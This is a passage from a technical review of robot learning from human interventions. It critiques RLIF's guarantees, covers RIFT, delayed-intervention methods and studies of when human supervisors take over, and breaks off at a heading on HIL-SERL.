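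J(π*) − J(π̃) ≤ min{ J(π*) − J(π_ref), J(π*) − J(π_E) } + δε/(1 − γ).

Here ε is the larger of two rates, measured in the states that π̃ visits: how often π̃ disagrees with the expert, and how often it disagrees with the reference policy. The corollary for DAgger is the earlier bound, which has only the expert's gap in place of the minimum.

Suppose the best policy earns 100, the reference policy 95 and the expert 60, and the last term in both bounds is 2. RLIF then falls at most 5 + 2 = 7 points short of the best policy, and DAgger at most 40 + 2 = 42. Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger.

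That conclusion doesn't follow from the bounds. They guarantee RLIF at least 93 points and DAgger at least 58, but DAgger may do better than its guarantee. The last term may also be larger for RLIF, because its ε is the larger of two disagreement rates. Luo and colleagues call the corollary a bound for DAgger, but the policy in it maximises the intervention reward, as RLIF's does. The corollary therefore describes RLIF with an expert who judges by their own value function, rather than a learner that copies labels.

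The proof has a more serious problem. Before reaching the theorem, Luo and colleagues derive that the return of π̃ is within δε/(1 − γ) of both the expert's return and the reference policy's. In the example, π̃ would have to earn between 58 and 62 and also between 93 and 97. No policy can do both, so the theorem cannot apply to an expert and a reference policy this far apart.

In the RLIF proof, the expert intervenes if the learner's action is worse than the reference policy's by more than δ, as measured by Q_ref, or worse than the expert's by more than δ, as measured by the expert's own Q. Luo and colleagues also assume that the expert's policy would not trigger interventions. But a policy that earns 60 where the reference policy earns 95 must often choose actions that are worse by more than δ under Q_ref, unless δ is large. The assumption therefore rules out the case that makes RLIF attractive,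 where the expert acts badly but judges well.

With a larger last term the theorem applies again, but it guarantees very little. The Hopper expert scores 15 and the learner scores 108. If we treat these scores as returns, the last term, δε/(1 − γ), has to be at least 93 for the learner to be within that distance of its expert. If the reference policy scores 110, the theorem then guarantees the learner a score of only 110 − 93 = 17, which a learner scoring 20 would also satisfy.

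A narrower claim does hold, and it explains more. The last section used an identity that adds up what a policy gains or loses by departing from the expert one step at a time. Apply it to the reference policy instead. Under the rule in the proof, a learner that avoids interventions never takes an action worth more than δ less than the reference policy's, and it loses nothing on steps where the two agree. Adding up these losses gives

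J(π̃) ≥ J(π_ref) − δε/(1 − γ),

where ε now counts only disagreement with the reference policy. The expert's return does not appear in this bound, so it may be as low as one likes. Nothing limits the learner from above either. Avoiding interventions means not being much worse than the reference policy, and a learner can do that by being better.

On this account, learning depends on the skill of the reference policy, as it depends on the expert's skill in DAgger. That policy was strong. Luo and colleagues' further tests on Walker2d show that the scores in the main comparison were obtained with a reference value function at the 110 level, even where the expert scored 20. Such a function also contains information about the task reward, since it estimates how much reward will follow each action. Korkmaz and Bıyık similarly say that most methods of this kind assume some access to the reward, either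 directly or through a Q-function.

For their proof, Luo and colleagues replace the reward of −1 for an intervention with a reward of 1 for every step without one, arguing that the two differ only by a constant. The change makes no difference if every attempt lasts equally long, but it affects what the theory can guarantee if an attempt can end early, for instance because a walking robot falls over. Under the −1 reward, ending the attempt avoids further penalties, including those from false alarms, while the reward in the proof favours carrying on.

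Luo and colleagues also bound the number of steps needed to come within η of the highest possible intervention reward. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound grows as S·C/((1 − γ)³η²), where S is the number of states and C is the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy takes an action in some state and how often the expert does. If the optimal policy passes through a state a hundred times as often as the expert, C is at least 100. The bound therefore gets worse when the expert rarely visits the states a good policy would visit, so an expert that acts poorly can still make learning slow even if it judges perfectly.

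### Where does a score of 108 come from?

The narrower bound would settle the matter if the simulations had used the rule in the proof. Instead, the weak expert in the simulations uses Q_ref to compare the learner's action with its own action, not with the reference policy's.

A learner that copied the weak Hopper expert exactly would always meet this standard. It would score 15 and be interrupted only by false alarms. A learner that scores 108 can't be interrupted any less often. The intervention reward therefore discourages actions that are clearly worse than the expert's, but by itself it doesn't favor a policy that scores 108 over one that scores 15.

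Pronovost and colleagues point out that if an expert instead steps in whenever the learner departs from the optimal action, only optimal behaviour avoids interventions, so the intervention reward fully determines what the learner should do. They regard RLIF as relying on interventions close to this kind. The intervention rule in the simulations comes close if the expert acts well, but not if the expert's own actions are poor.

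Something else must have led the learner to the better policy, probably the starting data, which came from expert-level demonstrations. Luo and colleagues set the reward to 0 at every step of these demonstrations, and 0 is the highest reward in RLIF. The learner therefore starts with examples of excellent behaviour that carry no penalty, while many of its own early actions carry one. Even without imitation, its value function will assign higher values to actions like those in the demonstrations wherever its own alternatives have led to interventions.

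The starting data can't be the whole explanation, though, because cloning them gives only 65 on Hopper and 45 on Walker2d. With the same data, RLIF also scores much lower when the expert intervenes at random or, on Walker2d, when the reference value function is weaker. Most plausibly, the scores are high because good demonstrations show the learner what to aim for, a strong reference value function penalises many of the actions that lead away from it, and RLPD finds a policy that fits both. Luo and colleagues did not simulate a strong reference value function with poor starting data, which would separate the effects of the first two.

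Their experiments on a real robot come closer to that test. The dataset began with only five suboptimal demonstrations, and a person stepped in when the arm seemed to be doing badly. RLIF learned to insert the peg in six rounds, which took about 20 minutes including computation and resets, and then succeeded in all 20 trials. In a second task, the arm had to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open, and a reward for this would be hard to program. After seven rounds, it succeeded in 19 of 20 trials.

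Expert-level demonstrations cannot explain the result here, and the operator had no trained value function to consult. The operator could also apply a higher standard than the simulated experts did when deciding to intervene. A person can take over because the peg is about to jam, whether or not her own next movement would be better.

Twenty trials is a small sample, since a policy with a true success rate of 86 per cent would succeed in all of them about one time in twenty. Luo and colleagues also don't report how often the operator could insert the peg or unfold the cloth without the learner's help. The results show that a person's interventions and a few poor demonstrations can be enough to learn a precise task, but they don't show whether the learner outperformed the person who taught it, or by how much.

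## What happens when the expert judges badly or interventions say little?

In RLIF's Walker2d experiment, the weak expert scored 20 and the learner scored 103. But the expert judged the learner using the value function of a much better policy, and the learner scored much lower when Luo and colleagues replaced that function with less reliable ones.

### Worse judges

Luo and colleagues compared three reference value functions, which they trained on data from policies scoring about 110, 60 and 10. Each of the three Walker2d experts used each value function in turn. The learner's scores, with their spread across runs, were:

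| Expert | Reference 110 | Reference 60 | Reference 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 109 ± 5 | 86 ± 19 | 79 ± 50 |
| Middling | 100 ± 6 | 71 ± 22 | 39 ± 20 |
| Weak | 103 ± 2 | 67 ± 8 | 34 ± 10 |

With the weak expert, the learner's score falls from 103 to 67 to 34 as the reference value function gets worse. With the best value function, a similar drop in the expert's acting skill lowers the score by only six points. But acting skill matters more when judgement is poor. With the worst value function, the learner scores 79 under the strong expert and 34 under the weak one, although the 79 varies by 50 points between runs.

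The learner's score of 34 is still higher than the weak expert's 20, probably because the learner started with expert-level data. Cloning that data scores 44 on its own, so a hundred rounds with a supervisor who both acted and judged badly left the learner no better than cloning, and perhaps worse.

A weak reference value function has two faults. It estimates the return if a weak policy made all the later decisions, so it undervalues a good action that the weak policy could not follow up. It is also learned from the states that policy reached, and if the robot soon falls over, the data include few examples of steady walking. Luo and colleagues did not test the two faults separately.

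### Random interventions

In another set of runs, the experts used no judgement at all and took over at random moments. RLIF's scores were:

| Task (scores of the three experts) | Strong expert | Middling expert | Weak expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen (90, 40, 10) | 42.9 | 34.1 | 28.3 |
| Walker2d (110, 70, 20) | 106.5 | 75.6 | 19.1 |
| Hopper (110, 40, 15) | 93.8 | 103.9 | 75.1 |

On Walker2d, the learner's average score is within six points of its expert's at every level, much as if it had cloned the expert, although RLIF never trains it to copy anyone. The likely reason is that the penalty for a takeover always falls on a step the learner took, while the expert's steps carry no penalty. Even if the takeovers are timed at random, the value function would then assign higher values to actions like the expert's, making RLIF a crude form of imitation.

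The other two tasks fit this account less well. On Hopper, the learner far outscores its weaker experts, so the starting demonstrations may have mattered more there. On the pen task, the learner scores below the clone's 54 with every expert.

Luo and colleagues' runs with implicit Q-learning, the alternative training method, make it clearer that random takeovers mainly teach how the expert acts, which helps only if the expert acts well. With strong experts, random takeovers gave better results than well-judged ones: 69 against 43 on the pen task, 80 against 20 on Walker2d and 38 against 26 on Hopper. With weak experts, random takeovers gave worse results: 12 against 41 on the pen task, 15 against 47 on Walker2d and 17 against 25 on Hopper.

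### Good judgement that comes too late

An expert may recognise mistakes correctly but react slowly. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, measured how such delays affect HG-DAgger on a simulated humanoid robot. Their expert program took over when the learner's recent errors added up to more than a threshold, so a higher threshold meant a later takeover. The same expert policy supplied the corrections in every case, and the datasets were the same size. The learner's average return was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. The return was therefore about a fifth lower with long delays than with short ones, even though the expert acted equally well.

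Late takeovers are also a problem for Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which penalises a fixed number of steps before each takeover. When delays are long and vary, penalising too few steps misses the original mistake, while penalising too many also covers harmless actions.

Zhu and colleagues propose asking the supervisor how late each takeover was. In their method, LfDI (learning from delayed intervention), the supervisor rates this from 1, for a minor mistake, to 4, for a crash that the supervisor could no longer prevent. LfDI then compares stretches of driving, and a stretch that led to a takeover must have a higher cost than one that did not, provided the supervisor was at least as tolerant during the first stretch as during the second. LfDI learns a cost for each action from many such comparisons, and the policy learns to avoid high-cost actions while still cloning the corrections.

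People supervised the learners in three simulated driving tasks. On a crowded four-lane highway, the car crashed or left the road in 34 per cent of attempts with LfDI, compared with 85 per cent for HG-DAgger and all attempts for EIL. The differences were much smaller on the other two tasks, a roundabout and a left turn at an intersection. Without extra recordings of unsupervised driving, LfDI's failure rate on the highway rose to 50 per cent.

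This remedy still depends on human judgement, because supervisors have to know how late they were. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the delays supervisors reported with the delay those supervisors had been told to aim for, the failure rate on the highway rose from 34 to 58 per cent.

### Correct interventions that leave the task open

A supervisor can also step in correctly and promptly every time and still give the learner too little information. Suppose she stops the arm only when it is about to break the peg. The arm could then avoid every intervention by never moving, without learning to do the task.

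Pronovost and colleagues make this precise by describing a policy in terms of how often it takes each action in each state:

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s and aₜ = a).

These frequencies add up to 1, and later steps count for less. Let φ(s, a) be the probability that the supervisor intervenes after action a in state s. The policy's overall intervention rate is then

I(d) = Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a),

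where the sum runs over all states and actions. Its return is a sum of the same kind, apart from a constant factor, with the true reward r*(s, a) in place of φ(s, a).

If policies can choose actions at random, the frequencies they can achieve form a *polytope*, a solid with flat sides. Because the intervention rate is a weighted sum of these frequencies, those with the lowest rate form one *face* of the solid. The face may be a single corner, an edge or a large side.

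The simplest example has only one state. At every step, a robot can insert a peg, press it against the rim or hold it still. Inserting earns a reward of 1, and the other actions earn nothing. A policy assigns a probability to each action, and the three probabilities add up to 1, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle whose corners are "always insert", "always press" and "always hold still". If the supervisor intervenes after every wrong action, only the "always insert" corner avoids interventions. If she intervenes only when the robot presses, every point on the edge between "always insert" and "always hold still" avoids them.

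Pronovost and colleagues measure the *informativeness* of an intervention rule by the largest difference in true reward between two policies d and d′ on the face:

max Σ (d(s, a) − d′(s, a)) r*(s, a).

A smaller measure means a more informative rule. In the example, the measure is 0 for the supervisor who intervenes after every wrong action. It is 1, the largest possible value, for the supervisor who intervenes only against pressing, because a robot that avoids her interventions may insert the peg every time or never. If the measure is at most ε, every policy that avoids interventions as well as possible comes within ε of the best such policy.

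The measure compares only policies on the face, so it can be 0 even when the face is in the wrong place. Suppose the supervisor wrongly believes that the robot should hold still, and intervenes whenever it does anything else. Only one corner remains, the measure is 0, and the robot earns nothing. Pronovost and colleagues avoid this case by assuming an expert who knows the optimal policy. A learner that only avoids interventions has no protection if a real supervisor's bad judgement puts the face in the wrong place, or if sparse judgement leaves it too large.

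In these terms, the weak Hopper expert in Luo and colleagues' simulations left a face large enough to contain both learners that scored 15 and learners that scored 108.

### The lander that stays in the air

When many policies avoid interventions, RLIF's behaviour depends on a small bonus for randomness, which its training method includes to encourage exploration. Assuming that at least one policy avoids interventions altogether, Pronovost and colleagues prove that, as this bonus shrinks towards zero, RLIF behaves like reinforcement learning in which no remaining action earns any reward and only randomness counts. In the triangle, with a supervisor who intervenes only against pressing, the robot would insert the peg half of the time and hold it still the other half.

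One demonstration of the problem uses Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which a small craft must land on a pad. The supervisor intervenes if the craft descends too fast near the ground, which a good pilot would never do. RLIF learned to avoid interventions by keeping away from the ground. Its behaviour also varied considerably between runs, as one would expect when the training signal doesn't distinguish between policies that avoid intervention.

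The bonus for randomness may even have encouraged the craft to stay in the air, because it can fire its engines almost at random high above the ground, whereas only a few commands keep the descent slow enough near the pad.

Something similar happens when people decide when to step in. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, ran RLIF on a simulated cabinet-opening task in which a person chose when to intervene and a trained program supplied the corrections. For the first 3,000 training steps, RLIF did about as well as a version that also received a reward for success and a penalty for unsafe behaviour. Its performance then fell quickly, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the lack of any guidance towards the goal. This was a single task, but the person's interventions evidently did not define it well enough.

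### Staying close to a prior policy

Pronovost and colleagues' remedy is to choose among the intervention-free policies with the help of a *prior policy*, π₀, which the learner has before any interventions. It might be a clone of some demonstrations. Their method, RIFT (residual intervention fine-tuning), makes the following quantity as large as possible:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( −φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω·KL(π(sₜ) ‖ π₀(sₜ)) ) ].

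The first term is the penalty for interventions. The second is a penalty for leaving the prior policy, where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the learner's action probabilities in a state differ from the prior's. The weight ω sets how much this second penalty counts. RIFT works as follows:

1. The learner starts from the prior policy and performs the task.
2. If the supervisor triggers an emergency stop, the attempt ends and the last step gets a reward of −1. All other steps get 0.
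3. The computer adds the steps to a dataset. A method called residual Q-learning then updates the policy, using these rewards and the prior's action probabilities, and the procedure returns to step 1.

The supervisor never has to touch the controls, so her skill at acting cannot affect the result through corrections. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) introduced this emergency-stop setting for learners that also receive a task reward. There, the stops save data by ending attempts that no longer teach the learner anything useful. In RIFT, the learner has no task reward, so it depends more on the stops.

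In the triangle example, suppose the supervisor intervenes only against pressing, and the prior policy inserts the peg 30 per cent of the time, presses 60 per cent and holds still 10 per cent. With a very small ω, RIFT removes pressing and keeps the prior's three-to-one ratio of inserting to holding still. The robot then inserts the peg 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for RLIF. With ω = 1, the second penalty would keep the robot pressing 36 per cent of the time.

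RIFT's best policy is guaranteed to have a lower intervention rate than the prior, unless the prior's rate is already as low as possible. RIFT penalizes a policy for interventions and for departing from the prior. The prior has no departure penalty, so another policy can have a lower total penalty only if its intervention penalty is lower. If the prior's intervention rate can be reduced at all, some small change to the prior lowers the total.

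This guarantee covers interventions, not success at the task. Pronovost and colleagues also bound the loss in true reward. If log π₀(a|s) is within ε of the true reward for every remaining action, the loss per step is at most 2ε + log A, where A is the number of actions. But when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there are three or more actions, log A alone exceeds the largest possible loss. The case for RIFT on real tasks therefore rests mainly on experiments.

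### How RIFT copes with weak, late and mistaken stops

In Lunar Lander, RIFT landed the craft under the rule against fast descents, even when Pronovost and colleagues tightened the rule enough to forbid the expert's usual way of landing. Under the tighter rule, the craft approached more slowly than in any of the expert's or the prior's flights, and sometimes circled back for a second try.

A different rule, about horizontal movement, did not cover hard landings, and some RIFT policies crashed into the ground. The prior policy evidently did not make up for everything the supervisor overlooked.

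In other tests, the supervisor stopped the craft when its action was worth less than the optimal one by more than a margin B. A larger B lets more mistakes pass, which makes the interventions less informative. RLIF did well only with small margins, while RIFT improved on the prior across the whole range. Its lead over RLIF was largest with large margins and a good prior. The same pattern held for two simulated robots, one running and one walking. On the running task, RLIF's robot bounced up and down and moved forward slowly, while RIFT's ran faster.

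Pronovost and colleagues then made the stops unreliable. Success rates in Lunar Lander were:

| Fault in the stops | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62–66% | 99% |
| 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Missed on 90% of the steps that call for one | 45% | 99% |
| Missed on 99% of those steps | 20% | 95% |
| False stop in about 90% of good attempts | 67% | 91% |
| False stop in about 99% of good attempts | 59% | 61% |

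Most of RLIF's figures are uncertain by 15 to 25 points either way, but its performance clearly collapses under long delays. This happens mainly because a penalty delayed by 32 steps follows 32 later actions as well as the mistake, and the learner has to work out which of them mattered. The discount factor cannot be the main cause, because at 0.99 per step a penalty keeps 72 per cent of its size after 32 steps. RIFT also has to work out which actions mattered, but it is constantly pulled towards a policy that usually tries to land.

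Missed stops do little harm because, on average, they only shrink the penalty. False stops are worse because they end the attempt and hide everything that would have followed. If they end 99 per cent of good attempts early, the learner rarely sees a landing.

RIFT also depends on how the program records a stop. If the program marks the stop as the end of the task, as would be natural, the learner loses all the later reward for staying close to the prior. In one test, this loss alone, with no intervention penalty, made the learner avoid interventions regardless of the consequences, and its success rate collapsed. Pronovost and colleagues therefore estimate the value of the state after the stop, as if the attempt had continued.

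They also simplified the second penalty in their experiments. Training with the prior's real action probabilities was sometimes unstable, even without interventions, so they replaced those probabilities with a bell curve around the prior's preferred action. The penalty then grows with the squared distance from that action. At the setting for Lunar Lander, moving one engine command by 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, adds a penalty of 0.05 per step, compared with 1 for an intervention. Values of the weight ω within a factor of ten of each other gave similar results.

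The comparison with RLIF is not quite fair to the original method. Pronovost and colleagues represent RLIF by running their own procedure with ω = 0. Luo and colleagues' learners also had the expert's corrections and, in the main simulations, expert-level starting demonstrations, which probably served some of the same purpose as the prior policy in RIFT.

### When the prior policy is no help

RIFT needs a prior policy that contains information about the task beyond what the interventions provide. Pronovost and colleagues show this by training a prior from scratch on the intervention penalty alone. It landed successfully in nearly half of its attempts, so it seemed like a reasonable starting point, but RIFT hardly improved it because it contained no information beyond the interventions.

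A prior can also favour the wrong actions. If the prior in the triangle inserts the peg 10 per cent of the time, presses 60 per cent and holds still 30 per cent, RIFT inserts only 25 per cent of the time, which is better than the prior but half as good as RLIF. Other ways of choosing a policy carry this risk too. Pronovost and colleagues prove that if at least two policies on the face differ in how often they take some action, then for any method of picking one, some true reward makes its choice wrong.

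Their experiments had no human participants. The priors were clones of an optimal policy, and the supervisors were simulated using either an optimal policy or simple rules about the craft's motion. Because the demonstrations were good, most of the priors' faults must have come from imperfect copying.

If the prior policy is instead cloned from the supervisor with the unsteady hand, the robot can inherit her faults in acting from it, even though she never corrects the robot by hand. For example, if all her demonstrations bring the peg in at a slight tilt, and she does not step in when the robot does the same, RIFT penalises the robot for straightening the peg.

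## Do people intervene in the way these methods assume?

Most of the supervisors so far have been programs that judge each step separately. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may not fully represent real people. Korkmaz and Bıyık concede that a person may wait to see how the robot's mistake develops before intervening, which their formula cannot capture.

A method that works with a simulated supervisor may fail with real people if they intervene differently. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore recorded when people took over from a learning robot and what they did next.

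### Single mistakes and stalled progress

Eight people with experience of remote control each supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, giving 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. They watched two camera views and steered the gripper with a 3D mouse when they took over. The robot learned by HIL-SERL, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards success and uses the corrections as extra data.

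Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its value function to judge individual actions. The only reward was for success, so the value is higher the closer the robot is to finishing. A state n steps from success has a value of about γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor.

They first divided the value of the robot's action by the value of the best action in the same state. This ratio was nearly the same in states where people intervened as in states where they did not, so single poor actions don't explain the interventions. But the change in value over the last k steps, V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋ₖ), was lower before interventions than at other times, for every participant and every task. People tended to intervene after the value had levelled off or dropped.

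These two explanations are closer than they look. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the arm stands still for one step. Success then comes one step later, so standing still is worth 99 per cent as much as the best action. Anyone who checks each action separately will see almost nothing wrong, however long the arm stays still. Luo and colleagues' simulated expert accepts any action worth at least 97 per cent of its own, so with such a value function it would interrupt a motionless arm only by mistake. A person who adds up the small losses will notice after a second or two. Zhu and colleagues' simulated supervisor adds up recent errors in a similar way.

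If people do react to stalls, RLIF's training signal becomes noisier. The learner's state may not include how long the robot has been stuck, so the same action in the same state sometimes brings a penalty and sometimes does not. This should slow learning, but it need not mislead the learner. If a takeover ends the attempt and comes after ten idle steps on average, the learner receives a penalty for about one idle step in ten. With a discount factor of 0.99, standing still then has a value of about −0.92, almost as bad as an immediate takeover.

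The learner could learn more about the task from interventions against stalling than from interventions against danger. The Lunar Lander craft avoided intervention by staying in the air, but a supervisor who objected to a lack of progress would have intervened.

### How well can a program predict a takeover?

Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated supervisor based on their finding. It intervenes with one probability if the value has changed by less than a threshold δ over the last k steps, and with another probability otherwise. They compared its predictions on human data with those of two other rules. One intervenes in response to single poor actions, as Luo and colleagues' expert does, and the other intervenes at random, at the same rate as people did. *Precision* is the share of predicted interventions that happened, and *recall* is the share of real interventions that the rule predicted.

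| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Single poor actions | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Lack of progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

Judging by the random rule's figures, people intervened on about 84 of every 1,000 steps. The progress rule would flag about 290 of those steps, 51 of them correctly. The single-action rule would flag about 330, 38 of them correctly. Progress is therefore the better predictor, but all three rules are weak. Even the progress rule is wrong more than four times out of five when it predicts an intervention.

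The comparison may also make the progress rule look better than it is. Teegavarapu and colleagues chose k and δ by searching for the best predictions on held-out human data, and they describe the test data the same way, so the two sets may overlap. They did not test Korkmaz and Bıyık's formula. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's own study, where people intervened 30 to 40 per cent of the time, the formula did better than always predicting no intervention.

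The chosen settings also make "stalled" a doubtful description. The rule counts progress as lacking only if the value falls by about 0.16 (δ = −0.158) over 9 steps (k = 9). If success is worth 1 and the discount is 0.99, a fall from 0.80 to 0.64 would be enough, and it would take the robot from about 22 steps away from success to about 44. That sounds more like dropping the object than getting stuck. A motionless arm would not cross this threshold. Under RLIF, a supervisor who reacts only to setbacks could therefore leave the lander in the air after all.

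The instructions may have shaped the main finding as well. Teegavarapu and colleagues asked participants to step in when the robot was unsuccessful or making insufficient progress, and the participants did so. They also had little reason to react to a single dangerous move, since nothing in a simulation can break. People might well step in sooner if a real robot were handling a glass jar.

Some independent evidence supports the role of progress. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot as it explored tunnels. Everyone watched the same four recorded missions and could help once in each, by giving the robot a point to drive to. Novices stepped in earliest and mentioned clear signs such as the robot stalling, being close to an obstacle or going over the same ground again. People with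 more experience waited longer, to give the robot time to free itself.

However, these participants were also told to help the robot explore efficiently, and the researchers had designed each mission around a place where it got stuck. The difference between novices and the rest may be the more useful result, although only five participants counted as experienced. A takeover may mean that the robot has stalled and, if the operator is experienced, that it is also unlikely to recover.

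### What people do once they take over

The reference value function also gives a way to grade the corrections. Let n(s, a) be the number of steps to success if the robot takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible, and let a* be the best action. Teegavarapu and colleagues define the suboptimality score as

n(s, a) / n(s, a*).

If the best action leads to success in 20 steps and the chosen one in 30, the score is 1.5. The step counts n(s, a) are calculated from the values, since Q(s, a) is roughly proportional to γ raised to the power n(s, a).

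Corrections scored 3.16 on average and full human demonstrations scored 1.91, where lower is better. The reference policy always scores 1.00 because its actions define the best ones. Corrections were worse than demonstrations for every participant. One likely reason is that a demonstrator plans the whole movement from a convenient starting position, while a correction has to start wherever the robot went wrong.

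The ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the scores. Taken literally, a score of 3.16 at 40 steps from success means that one brief command added about 86 steps. States close to the goal probably raise the average a lot, because two wasted steps there can turn a score of 1 into 3. The value function may also be inaccurate for human actions that the reference policy rarely takes.

Teegavarapu and colleagues then scored each takeover as a whole, dividing the number of steps closer to success it brought the robot by the number of steps it lasted. A score of 1 matches the reference policy's pace. People were slower than this in 83 per cent of takeovers, and in 30 per cent they left the robot further from success than when they took over.

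When actions were compared step by step, the human's was worth more than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections, where chance would give 50. Some of the shortfall may reflect a difference in strategy. Teegavarapu and colleagues note that a person may grasp an object from the left when the robot's final policy grasps it from the right. A value function learned mainly from one approach could undervalue the first steps of the other.

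In 30 to 48 per cent of corrections, then, the person had no better action to offer, and Luo and colleagues' simulated expert would have had no reason to intervene. People evidently take over because something has gone wrong, whether or not they have a better action. This hurts HG-DAgger, which copies the person's action. It doesn't directly hurt RLIF, but it means real interventions follow a different rule from the one in RLIF's simulations.

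### The same robot, a different moment

RLIF penalises only the step just before a takeover, so it matters how consistently people time their takeovers. In *GAINS*, Zhang and colleagues collected 100 videos of a robot policy failing at 52 manipulation tasks. Two operators watched every video five times and marked when they would have intervened. For both, more than half of the marks differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. One operator was much less consistent than the other, with 39 per cent of marks differing by 20 to 50 frames and 13 per cent by more than 100.

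Luo and colleagues' robot arm receives ten commands a second, so 10 frames is about three steps and 100 frames is about 33. A shift of that size could matter a great deal, since RLIF failed in most of its Lunar Lander attempts when every stop came 8 or 32 steps late.

The timing study is small, though, and the operators watched recordings without holding any controls. By the fifth viewing they may have remembered what was about to go wrong and marked it earlier, which would exaggerate the inconsistency. Every video ended in failure, so the study could not measure how often people interrupt a robot that would have succeeded.

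*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of error. Sixty people each supervised a real robot arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and could push the arm to another hole if it was heading for the wrong place. The researchers fixed the arm's movements in advance so that, without help, it would succeed in 75 per cent of attempts for half of the participants and 25 per cent for the other half.

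| Robot | Failures that people did not correct | Successes that people "corrected" |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed in 75% of attempts | 2.8% | 9.8% |
| Would succeed in 25% of attempts | 11.3% | 2.0% |

Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite, that people would trust the better robot and let more of its mistakes pass. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. People also corrected the competent robot earlier when its path was easy to read.

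Luo and colleagues' simulated expert makes both errors at a constant 5 per cent. If Wang and colleagues' result carries over to a robot that is learning, people would miss more mistakes at the start of training and raise more false alarms towards the end. That would be a problem for Expert Intervention Learning, which counts every uninterrupted step as approved. The averages in the table imply that when people left the poor robot alone, it was about to fail roughly a quarter of the time. (Wang and colleagues themselves report 4 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures.)

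Each participant saw only one level of competence, so the study doesn't show how a person's standards change as one robot improves. Zhu and colleagues assume that supervisors become less attentive as they begin to trust the robot, and so take over later. In their driving experiments, the supervisor sometimes took over late without being asked to, either because they didn't react in time or because they saw a mistake developing slowly and waited to see whether the car would recover.

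The interface also affects the timing of interventions. Jiang and colleagues' headset showed operators the robot's planned motion, which let them take over earlier. It also helped them decide when to hand back control, which they did once the robot's new plan looked acceptable. An intervention rule fitted to people watching an ordinary screen may not describe people who can see the robot's plan.

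### Six methods with real supervisors

To find out which methods work with real interventions, Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six methods on two of the simulated tasks, lifting an object and moving a can. The 48 training runs lasted 8,000 steps on the lifting task and 12,000 on the can task. Two of the methods were versions of Q-OIL, the team's own method, which uses corrections as hints about what to explore. The other four were HIL-SERL, HG-DAgger, RLIF and a method that combines cloning with reinforcement learning. All except HG-DAgger and RLIF also learned from a reward for success.

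Q-OIL did best. HG-DAgger sometimes succeeded, and Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute its weaker results to copying poor corrections. RLIF did not learn the tasks within the available steps.

HIL-SERL did not learn them either, although it received the reward for success, so both methods may have had too little training time. In the same team's experiments with simulated supervisors, training lasted 100,000 steps, eight to twelve times as long. RLIF's failure is therefore not clear evidence that human interventions misled it or that it needed a reward. Teegavarapu and colleagues chose the training budget, and a short one favours a method designed to learn quickly.

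But the number of steps cannot be the whole explanation. Luo and colleagues' real robot arm learned to insert a peg in about 20 minutes with a person supervising. At ten commands a second, that is at most 12,000 steps, since some of the time went to resets and computation. The length of an attempt may matter more. The peg task allowed 50 steps per attempt, while the longer of the two simulated tasks, presumably the one with the can, takes about 400, so 12,000 steps cover 240 attempts at the peg task but only 30 at the simulated one. A longer attempt also makes it harder to work out which action led to a takeover. Luo and colleagues' operator, whom they describe as an expert user, may also have timed the interventions better than the four participants did.

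Other groups have also had trouble with RLIF. Korkmaz and Bıyık found it unreliable with few samples. Zhang and colleagues found that it performed poorly on a real robot plugging in a USB connector, even after they added a reward for success. They suspect that the operator intervened late or wrongly because the view was partly blocked. All three groups compared RLIF with a method of their own, but they used different robots and tasks. Together, their results suggest that RLIF often needs more data, or better-timed interventions, than a short session with a person provides.

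Teegavarapu and colleagues repeated the six-way comparison with simulated supervisors. The methods ranked in the same order as with the real supervisors when the simulated supervisor reacted to a lack of progress. Reacting to single poor actions gave HG-DAgger an advantage, and random interventions improved HIL-SERL's results. Six methods can be ordered in 720 ways, so an exact match by chance is unlikely, but the human ranking comes from four people and two tasks.

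The choice of simulated supervisor can therefore change which method seems best, and both Luo and colleagues and Korkmaz and Bıyık tested their methods with simulated supervisors that behaved as those methods assume. RLIF's scores above 100 with weak experts depended on a supervisor that intervened based on single actions, but a rule of that kind predicted fewer than half of the real interventions. Luo and colleagues' two real-robot tasks should count for more than those scores as evidence about learning from people, even with only 20 trials each.

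## How much does a separate measure of success add?

The human supervisors in Teegavarapu and colleagues' studies intervened at inconsistent times and often had no better action to offer. A reward for success makes both faults less damaging, because the learner no longer has to infer the goal from the supervisors' actions.

In the earlier one-state example, RLIF's reward was the same for inserting the peg as for holding it still, because the supervisor intervened only against pressing. With a reward of 1 for each insertion, only inserting is rewarded, whatever the supervisor objects to.

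The learner can also use the reward to evaluate her corrections. Suppose she needs 50 steps to free a jammed peg and insert it, and the learner later finds a way that takes 30. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value from the jammed state is about 0.61 for her way and 0.74 for the shorter one, so the learner switches. Her clumsy correction was still useful because it led to a success that the learner might never have reached by chance.

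### HIL-SERL

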